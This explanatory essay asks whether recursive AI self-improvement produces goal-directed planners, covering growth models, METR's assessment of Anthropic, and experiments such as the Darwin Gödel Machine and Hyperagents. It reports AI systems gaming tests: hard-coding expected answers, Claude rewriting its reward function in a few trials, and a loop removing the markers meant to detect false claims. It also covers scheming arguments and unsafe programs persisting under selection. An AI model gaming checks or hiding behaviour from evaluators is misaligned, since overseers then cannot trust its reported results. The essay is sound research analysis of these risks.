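AI systems now often cheat to get better scores, for example by writing a test's expected answers into a program instead of making the program work. Turner considers this a different problem from reward-seeking, because the AI is finding an unintended way to do the task and may not be pursuing reward itself. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step into rewriting its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. But he now thinks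 reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models are trained on text about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is more worried. In 2026 he warned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. This could happen even if Turner is right about what goes on inside them. A model that has learned to do whatever raises its score may be dangerous whether it values the score or just has very flexible habits for raising it.

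Step 4 depends less on which goal an AI plans for than on whether it plans for one. An AI would be an optimizer whether it sought reward or the post. Turner's argument undermines the idea that reinforcement learning produces optimizers by definition, but leaves open how often it produces them in practice.

### Counting the possible goals

Another way to predict what training will find is to count the possibilities. In the general form given by *counting arguments in ai safety*, if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

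Joe Carlsmith, a researcher on AI risk, discussed an argument of this form in a report on scheming, which is when an AI pretends to share its developers' goals so that it can pursue its own later. Nearly any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to pretend, while relatively few goals would make it sincerely do what its developers want, so a schemer might seem more likely.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that, by the same reasoning, neural networks wouldn't work. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs, and we show it 20 new photos. There are 2²⁰ (about a million) ways to label them, all compatible with a perfect record on the photos it trained on, but only one is completely right. If training picked among them at random, the network would get about half the new photos wrong. Trained networks usually do far better,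 because training strongly favours some solutions over others.

Critics answered that networks generalize well partly because researchers spent years finding methods that make them generalize, and that nobody yet knows equivalent methods for preventing scheming. Some accepted that a strict count proves little but still gave weight to a looser version of the argument, which says that if many different goals would all do well in training, getting the intended one would take some luck or skill.

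Researchers trained a network to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the network learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. Moving the coin in a small percentage of the training levels largely fixed the problem, but the researchers had to know to vary the coin's position.

The case for learned planners doesn't depend on counting alone, because Hubinger and colleagues give a specific reason to expect them, which is that training tends to favour compact networks. Belrose and Pope also doubt that AIs have inner goals separate from their behaviour. The Sokoban studies are evidence against a strong version of this doubt, since researchers found plans inside a network and changed its behaviour by editing them.

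### The comparison with evolution

Evolution is the clearest case of a search that produced highly capable planners without anyone intending it. It selected for leaving more offspring, but people act for the sake of things like pleasure, love and curiosity. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses this example to explain learned optimizers. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to argue that AI will end up with preferences very unlike ours. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on such comparisons instead of a theory that data could refute.

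Pope has argued that evolution is a poor guide to training because evolution shaped how people learn but left most of what they learn to experience. Training acts directly on what a network does. If a network starts to plan for the wrong thing and this affects its answers, the next update can correct it, whereas evolution had no way to correct a person's values during their lifetime.

Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and note another difference. Evolution selects DNA, which determines the brain's structure only indirectly. A human genome has about three billion letters, far too few to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Evolution therefore had to find compact instructions for building a brain, and a brain that can plan is a compact way to get a great deal of complicated behaviour. Training adjusts each connection in a network directly,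 so it may depend less on planners to produce such behaviour.

Evolution also didn't converge on planners. Plants make up most of the living matter on Earth, and they survive on responses already shaped by evolution, without planning. But evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, and grass does both as well as people do. Developers who select AI for ability at nearly everything use a measure on which grass would score very badly, so a search for superintelligence would favour planners more consistently than evolution has.

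## How far can a loop of AI improving AI run?

Even if a search for better AI favours planners, it may run out of improvements before it finds a superintelligent one. Steps 1 and 2 of the convergence argument are that AI will become able to design AI, and that its improvements will then lead to further improvements until it is well past human level. Economists can model this loop with two short equations, and the outcome depends mostly on a single number.

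### Two equations

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a fixed stock of computer chips. Let R be all the research that people and AI have done so far. The model assumes that

A = Rʳ

where r is the returns to research. Doubling R multiplies A by 2ʳ, so if r is 2, doubling the total research doubles the software level twice.

Once AI does all the research, better software means more research per month. The second equation makes the speed of research proportional to A:

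dR/dt = kA

where k is a constant. This assumes that AI systems go along with the work instead of refusing to build their successors, as Salib predicts. Together, the equations give

growth rate of A = kr × A^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive, so the growth rate rises as A rises. If r is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the growth rate falls as A rises but never reaches zero. If r is exactly 1, A grows at a steady percentage rate.

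The same result follows from how long each doubling takes. To double A, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI doing that research is now twice as productive. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the last. With r = 2, that is about 71% as long, and with r = 0.5 it is twice as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model gives these times:

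| r | First three doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17 | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 | 1,023 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. A modest difference in r, such as 0.8 versus 1.2, changes the forecast by nearly two decades.

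No real process could follow the r = 2 curve to its end. Infinitely many doublings would fit into

12 / (1 − 0.707) ≈ 41 months

so A would become infinite in month 41. The model becomes unrealistic well before that. The eighteenth doubling would have to take about a day, and developers need much longer than that to train a large model.

Software also has a limit. A fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so one of them must be the best, and r has to fall as developers get close to it. Some kinds of software are already near their limit. Any method that sorts a million names by comparing two at a time will sometimes need at least 18.5 million comparisons, and merge sort, which von Neumann devised in 1945, never needs more than about 19 million. Nobody knows how far AI is from its own limit. If the first AI that can do all AI research is a millionth as efficient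 as the best possible one, its efficiency can double about 20 times, but if it is a tenth as efficient, only about three times.

### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company while the stock of hardware stayed the same. They estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Between 2012 and 2017, for example, the computing power needed to run image recognition at a given standard fell to one eighteenth, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If total research in the field had doubled every 20 months (an invented figure), r would be 20/15, or about 1.3.

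Eth and Davidson reviewed evidence from several areas of AI and computer science and found that software probably improves faster than research effort grows, which puts r above 1. If so, the first AI systems able to automate all AI research could produce far more advanced ones within months.

Both sides of this comparison are rough. It measures research effort by the number of human researchers, which leaves out the growing computing power they use. Improvements in ability are also harder to count than improvements in efficiency. Eth and Davidson give the example of ChatGPT. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 to hold a conversation and added a simple interface, which made the model much more useful, but it is hard to decide how many doublings that counts as.

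Automation could also give the loop a fast start, because companies could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* separates this initial speed-up from r. Suppose automation immediately makes research four times faster, so that the first doubling takes three months instead of 12. With r = 2, the whole sequence of doublings would take about ten months. With r = 0.5, the next two doublings would take six months and 12 months, returning progress to its original pace. Fast progress just after automation would therefore be weak evidence that an explosion had begun.

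### Whether experiments need ever more computing power

Eth and Davidson discuss two obstacles to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months. Eth and Davidson expect both to slow progress, but think better software could overcome them, since it has made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past.

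However, if developers find a way to train a model with a quarter of the computation, they can either finish a three-month run in about three weeks or spend the three months training a much stronger model, but not both. A loop that has to keep shortening its training runs will therefore gain less ability from each improvement.

The limit on experiments has caused more disagreement. A common formula for combining two inputs, called Cobb–Douglas, gives

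research speed = K^(2/3) × L^(1/3)

where K is computing power for experiments and L is the work of human or AI researchers. The exponents are roughly the ones in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. If K stays fixed, eight times as much work only doubles the speed of research. That cuts the effective returns to about a third, which by the post's estimate puts them below 1. In the growth model above, r would then have to be more than 3 for progress to accelerate. The post proposes ways to test such assumptions, for example by giving research teams computing budgets chosen at random.

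Cobb–Douglas assumes that extra thought can partly make up for missing chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from data on AI companies, and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, computing power and labour are strong substitutes, so a large number of AI researchers could make progress with few chips by designing better experiments. Their other model accounts for the growing amount of computing power needed for experiments at the scale of the largest models, and with it they found almost no substitution. If so, a company with enough chips for 100 such experiments could run only 100, whether it had a thousand researchers or a million, and only ten once each experiment needed ten times as much computing power.

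Whitfill and Wu warn that their data are limited, especially on wages and research computing. The answer probably also varies by research idea. An engineer can test a faster way of loading data in minutes, but testing a training method that helps only very large models requires a very large model.

Other shortages could also slow the loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists data, the computing power that runs the AI researchers, and human labour, which becomes scarce if AI can do only some parts of research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this last problem. In its model, better software lets each chip do more research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If this share starts at 20% and halves whenever the software becomes four times better, it falls to 10% after the first fourfold improvement and 5% after the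 second. The tasks depend on one another, so the human tasks hold back the rest until few human tasks are left. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it doesn't show whether those would stop the loop first.

### Thorstad's case against sustained explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that its intelligence would then grow faster and faster until it was orders of magnitude greater than ours. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad considers such claims extraordinary, so he wants correspondingly strong evidence for them.

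A period of accelerating growth is not enough to show that growth will keep accelerating, because such periods often end. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. In late 2026, it is a little over eight billion.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, from 1971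 to 2014, but they needed far more money and labour to do it because their research became 18 times less productive.

Ideas also get harder to find in the growth model, even when growth explodes. With r = 2, each doubling takes 41% more research than the last, but the AI doing the research is twice as productive. Growth can explode if productivity rises faster than difficulty. By this standard, Thorstad's chip example is a good case for the other side. In 43 years, hardware capacity doubled about 21 times, while the research effort needed to keep it doubling rose about 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, which gives an r of roughly 5. There was no explosion because faster chips did not do the research that produced the next ones. Drug research fits Thorstad's argument better.

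Thorstad also objects that intelligence could grow much more slowly than A, the quantity researchers are measuring, and this calculation doesn't address that. The number of transistors on a chip grew about 33-millionfold in 50 years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also expects growth to run into bottlenecks and physical limits, as nearly all growth does.

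Philosophers have offered arguments for an intelligence explosion that don't depend on past trends. David Chalmers noted that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person made a huge difference to what they could design, since Turing helped invent the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation at one level of ability, and doesn't show that the same would happen at every higher level. Bostrom suggested that progress might suddenly become easier after a breakthrough, such as the first working copy of a human brain in software. Thorstad accepts that it might for a while, but sees no reason to think it would stay easy long enough to produce an explosion.

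*Rebooting the singularity* defends the singularity hypothesis against critics like Thorstad with philosophical and empirical arguments, and concludes that people should take it more seriously than many have. Thorstad's case is strongest against confident predictions of an explosion. The burden of proof he describes doesn't show that r is below 1, and he doesn't claim that an explosion is physically impossible.

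### Growth that is slower but still goes far

The convergence argument depends on AI getting well past human level, but not on growth accelerating. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips improve about 1.5-fold, spending on them grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together, these raise "effective compute", the computing power developers would have needed to get the same results with older methods, about tenfold a year. Even if spending stayed flat, they expect the computing cost of a given AI task to fall at least fourfold a year. At that pace, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years.

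Making AI cheaper doesn't necessarily make it more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues point out that if each equal step in ability takes ten times more effective compute than the last, exponential growth in compute will produce only linear progress in ability. If ability grows in proportion to compute, progress will be exponential. They think recursive self-improvement could make growth even faster. They also think frictions would eventually slow it until ability plateaus, giving an S-shaped curve, though nobody knows when the slowdown would begin.

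Several factors could slow a loop of AI improving AI. Investors may not be able to keep increasing their spending at the present rate. Developers may run out of good data, although AI could generate more by acting in simulations and in the real world. More advanced systems may need so much computing power that they remain expensive to run despite efficiency gains. Tasks that only people can do may become bottlenecks. The current approach to AI may also reach its limits by the end of the decade.

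Anthropic adds that a shortage of chips or electricity could hold back progress, and that more computing power and data might not produce the judgement of a great researcher. It considers a stall unlikely because none of the abilities it can measure has levelled off so far.

A plateau would refute step 2 only if it came early. World population growth is slowing, but only after the population grew about fivefold in a little over a century. Similarly, a loop that flattened out after a thousandfold improvement would fall short of a singularity, but it might already have produced superintelligence.

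### What AI already does in AI research

Until recently, people argued about this loop without much data from inside AI companies. Anthropic has since reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026. In the second quarter of that year, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because more code doesn't always mean more progress. When it asked 130 research employees in March how much AI increased their output, the median answer was about fourfold, and Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower.

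Claude is especially good at tasks with a clear measure of success. In Anthropic's usual test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so we shouldn't expect real training to become 52 times faster.

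Deciding what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen badly, and asked Claude models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. But Anthropic had selected for mistakes, and in 127 other cases, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Claude could therefore help researchers avoid many mistakes and still not be ready to replace their judgement.

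Anthropic has also let agents run a whole project. The question was whether a weaker AI can reliably supervise a stronger one, and the score was the share of the performance gap between the two that a method closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and the scoring, but the agents designed every experiment. The method did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic model would lead one to expect this kind of failure, since researchers who can't trust small experiments have to run large ones.

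OpenAI's research intern has a similarly limited role, but Altman has said he expects a full AI researcher by 2028. Until then, people are likely to be a bottleneck at both companies. At Anthropic, Claude began producing code faster than people could review it, so review became one of the slowest parts of the work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these figures shows how much faster the models themselves are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to find out. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, studied its internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

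METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index of many benchmarks, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The lower estimate might mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

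METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's AI development. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR found no bottlenecks holding Anthropic back. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

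Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks, which would help most in estimating r. Anthropic said the removed information could help other developers move faster.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers METR's tests of public models, found that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

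If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute, and faster researchers speed up only the algorithms. Suppose algorithms used to provide 60% of progress and compute 40%. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve about 2.7 times as fast to double total progress, since (2 − 0.4) / 0.6 ≈ 2.7.

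Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so a 2.7-fold speedup takes about 7 times as much labour. Cotra's range at this stage is 4 to 9 times. She then raises her estimate to about 10 times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and it relies on a kind of formula that conflicts with Whitfill and Wu's second model. If extra labour can't replace experiments at all, no amount of it would explain the acceleration.

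Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) draws a similar conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Forecasters who expected slow automation were wrong about 2026. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

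The data don't yet show that r is above 1. Progress speeds up whenever AI takes over more of the research, whatever r is, and this can continue for years while there are still human tasks to automate. r determines whether the pace keeps rising only after those tasks run out. Anthropic's stock of chips is also growing, whereas Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if the supply of chips stayed fixed. METR's findings are strong evidence that step 1 is well under way and that the loop in step 2 has started, but much weaker evidence about how far the loop will go.

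### Limits outside the laboratory

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations can change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They also see AI advancing further on tasks with verifiable answers than on open-ended ones. METR's figures mostly cover verifiable tasks, so they may overstate how much better AI has become at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty.

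Anthropic makes a similar point about the world outside AI companies. Even a much more intelligent AI would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use, and it couldn't bring an election forward. Such delays limit what AI can do for patients or voters more than they limit the loop, because most AI research is done on computers. An AI company could therefore have a superintelligence while daily life outside looked much as it does now. But to design a better AI for running hospitals, the loop would need results from hospitals, which arrive slowly.

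### The same curve for different systems

In the growth model, A is only a number. One company might reach a given level with thousands of narrow services under human direction, as Drexler proposes, and another with a single agent that manages its own research for years. If both had the same r and the same starting speed, they would follow the same curve. Genewein and colleagues think AI could get from human level to superintelligence through larger systems, a new approach to building AI, large collectives of agents or recursive improvement, and that these could happen together. Even a very fast loop might therefore produce many systems working together, much like an economy, rather than a single mind.

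The speed of the loop could still affect which kind of system wins. Suppose research by agents that choose their own experiments had an r of 1.2, while research by services that wait for people had an r of 0.8. Starting from the same point, the agents would finish ten doublings in about 6 years and the services in about 25, so a company using services would fall far behind. Gwern's argument about competition would then become a prediction about growth, but nobody has measured r separately for the two.

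A fast loop would also leave people less time to examine each new system, so an unintended aim could pass through more generations before anyone noticed it. Slowing the loop would give them more time, but every round would still select planners if they scored higher on the tests.

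## What self-improving systems and long-running agents have done so far

Researchers have built small loops in which AI systems edit themselves and keep the versions that do well. These loops are much weaker than the one Good imagined, but they give us some idea of what a search for capability selects. Companies have also given agents long tasks, and some have gone past the limits their developers set.

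### A coding agent that edits its own code

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would have to prove that a change to itself is an improvement. In practice, nobody can prove this for a complicated AI agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. This first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. On SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from real software projects, the language model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

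The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring but giving every agent some chance.
2. The parent studies logs of its own attempts at coding problems and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes that feature into its code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a coding test. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

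After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench problems, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The archive mattered because the path to the best SWE-bench agent included two drops in score. A search that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded those versions and might have stopped at a local peak, as some of niplav's simulated programs did.

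Most of the changes were better tools and working methods. The agent could now view a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and replace one piece of text at a time. It also began to make several attempts at each problem and have a language model choose the best. This comes close to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, since the system searches possible answers for one that scores well. A search for coding ability therefore added a form of optimization that the original agent lacked, which is a small piece of evidence for step 4. But the agent was optimizing its answer to the current problem, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues report no sign of a goal that lasted beyond that problem.

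The experiment can't show whether such a search would give goals to a system that lacks them, because it started with an agent and tested only agents. The underlying model also stayed the same. Retraining it would have taken far more computing power, though Zhang, Hu and colleagues hope later versions will do so. People also chose the tests and wrote the rules for picking parent agents.

The improvements carried over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent solved 59.5% of the problems, compared with 19% for the original agent. But the search was expensive, and one SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The best agent from that run still performed worse than the best proprietary agents.

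Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour in the agents, but the system did game its score in a separate experiment. The Decoder, a news site about AI, describes a test in which the system learned to flag false claims, such as an agent saying it had run tests when it hadn't. In some cases the system removed the markers used to detect these claims instead of solving the problem. Turner's argument about reward suggests that this can happen without an agent wanting a high score. The loop keeps edits that raise the score, including those that defeat the purpose of the test.

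### An editing procedure that can itself be edited

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, takes better results on coding challenges to mean that the system has also become better at improving itself. This is plausible because the system improves itself by writing code. A higher score on a poetry-writing test would be little evidence that it had become better at editing its own program.

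Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, tried to remove this dependence on coding. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the assigned work, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. The loop can therefore also improve the improver in Liu and colleagues' formula. The first meta agent's instructions simply told it to modify any part of the code.

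In one experiment, the system worked for 100 rounds on both predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. On papers it had not seen, its median accuracy over five runs rose from 0 to 71%. Part of this gain was easy, because the first agent scored 0 only by giving its answers in the wrong format. But when the researchers kept the original meta agent for the whole run, it failed to fix even the format problem, and the median stayed at 0.

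The robot task tested whether the system could handle a new goal. During the search, agents wrote rewards for walking forward, but in the final test they had to write one that would get the robot's body as high as possible. With the hyperagents' rewards, the robot nearly always learned to jump. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine to both tasks by hand, and with its rewards the robot often learned only to stand tall. The hyperagents had higher median scores than this adapted version on both tasks, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

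The meta agent began to record the scores of every version and to keep a memory of its conclusions and plans. In one entry, it noted that version 55 judged papers most accurately but rejected too many and that version 64 was better balanced, and it planned to combine their strengths next. In a later entry, it noted that a correction had gone too far, and it set target ranges for the next version's accuracy and rejection rate.

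This memory is the closest thing to a standing goal in these experiments. One version of the program wrote a plan and a later version carried it out, so a series of versions can pursue an aim for longer than any single version lasts. Drexler wanted to stop some AI services from remembering earlier jobs, but in these experiments the search added memory without anyone asking for it, apparently because it helped.

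However, the plans were ways to raise a score that people had chosen. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did not let the system change the scoring, the tasks, the underlying model or the number of rounds. In the main experiments, it also couldn't change the rule for picking parents. Everitt and colleagues' theorem concerns whether an agent that could rewrite its goal would keep it, and a system that can't change its own score doesn't face that choice.

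### Testing the improver separately

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) shows how an improver that never changes can seem to get better. In its example, systems A and B both score zero. Any improver adds 0.1 to A's score and 0.8 to B's, because B is easier to improve. If a loop works on A first and on B later, its improver will seem to have become eight times as effective. To rule this out, researchers can give an early improver and a later one the same starting system and the same budget, then compare the results.

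Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies of AI systems that improve AI, 90 of which described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of those 90, 26 claimed that the system had become better at making improvements. 23 of the 26 reported some relevant comparison, but only four gave an early and a later version of the system the same starting material and a matched budget.

The results of such comparisons vary. In one study, an updated improver added 7.2 points to a system's score, while the original added 4.9 to a copy of the same system. In another, an improver discovered by automated search finished at 0.780 and one engineered by people finished at 0.782, so the researchers called the result inconclusive.

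Random variation can also look like progress. Suppose an AI proposes 99 changes, none of which makes any difference, and each test score includes an independent random error with a standard deviation of σ. A loop that accepts every new highest score would accept about four of these changes. Chen and colleagues show that, if the errors follow a bell curve, its score would rise on average by

2.51 × σ

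If σ were 3 percentage points, a useless loop would appear to gain about 7.5 points. A little of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain may have been this kind of luck. Its score rose by 24 points, from 14% to 38%, on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided its search, but by only 16.5 points on the full benchmark. The improvement was real but smaller than the gain on those 50 tasks.

Repeating the whole loop would help to separate luck from progress, but only 22% of the 90 studies reported checking the results of two or more complete runs. Chen and colleagues' figures have some error, because an AI assistant made the first classification of each study. A human coder also classified a random sample, and a third reader sided with the human in 174 of the 177 cases where the two disagreed. In the corrected sample, only 14% of these studies had checked repeated runs. The audit concerns what researchers report,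 so it doesn't show that their loops fail to improve anything.

Chen and colleagues objected that *Hyperagents* had tested its meta agents on a new job without separating them from their task agents. The November 2026 version of *Hyperagents* largely answers this with an experiment on grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds, the original meta agent typically failed to improve a simple grader. A meta agent from the earlier runs, starting with the same grader, typically raised its accuracy from 0 to 62%. Moving only the task agent to the grading job produced a gain of just 10 points.

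The meta agent had therefore learned something useful about improving agents in general. But the simple grader scored 0 because it answered in the wrong format, so the meta agent's advantage may have come partly from fixing the format. The advantage also shrank over time. After 200 rounds in which the systems could edit everything, those with earlier experience reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues accept that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement. Their results also don't provide an estimate of r, the returns to research.

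Some newer systems try to select more directly for the ability to improve, which step 2 requires. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform, because the best coder in an archive may have descendants that perform poorly.

### Unsafe programs that survive selection

A self-improvement loop can also preserve unwanted behaviour. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied programs that must check whether someone has permission before they act. Suppose a language model makes such a program more efficient by having it store each answer and check again only when the user's access token changes. The new program passes every test. Later, the service lets users delegate permission to others and withdraw it without changing the token. The new program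 will then keep acting for people who have lost permission.

The experiment followed 48 histories of programs that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had edited over many rounds. It used existing software for self-improving systems, including parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The permission rules changed after eight rounds. At round 100, the loop was still selecting an unsafe program in 22 of the 48 histories, although each of their archives contained a correct one. The unsafe programs had earned high scores under the old rules, and the loop kept using those scores.

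Retesting the archived programs under the new rules led to a safe choice in all 48 histories. However, six of the chosen programs still behaved unsafely under unfamiliar combinations of events, so retesting helps only with faults that the tests can detect.

Unsafe programs can also survive after a loop detects that they are unsafe. A common rule keeps the current program running if it and all its proposed replacements fail. In 14 cases where this happened, keeping the current program never restored safety, whereas going back to the original program always did. Repairs also worked better when the AI edited the original program instead of the current one. When both methods started from the same 42 failed programs, six rounds of editing the current version left 14 unsafe, compared with one for the original.

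These programs persisted because of the rules for choosing among them, even though none was trying to survive. This is what we would expect from Hendrycks's argument about selection.

In a related experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, programs that were fully tested in every round ended up fully correct, and their running costs still fell by more than 43% on average, not counting the cost of testing. This is encouraging, but the tasks were small, the models doing the editing never changed, and the researchers started with a correct program and knew what a violation looked like. A hidden aim would be much harder to test for than a missing permission check.

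### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In most of these experiments, people decided how long the search should run. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let language models decide when to stop. Each model could rewrite its system prompt (the instructions it reads before a conversation begins), which started out empty. In every round, the model drafted a new prompt, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and either adopted it or declared itself finished.

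In each run, Stroganov assigned the model no goal, asked it to make itself happier, or asked it to make a better version of itself. The model decided what "happier" or "better" meant. Six models did three runs under each of the three conditions, for a total of 54. Runs normally had a limit of 20 rounds.

Stroganov also tested a sample of edits from the runs in which the model was asked for a better version. A model answered the same question with its old prompt and its new one, and a judge chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if the judge chose the same answer both times.

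| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop | Average number of prompts adopted | Effect of sampled edits: better / worse / no clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 17.7 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 18.0 | 0 / 0 / 20 |

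The Claude models always stopped, usually after adopting no more than three prompts. GPT-4o stopped in only 11% of its runs. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue past the limit, and it was still going after 101 rounds. (The average in the table counts this run as 20.) Models also stopped more often when they had no assigned goal (15 of 18 runs) than when they were asked for a better version (7 of 18).

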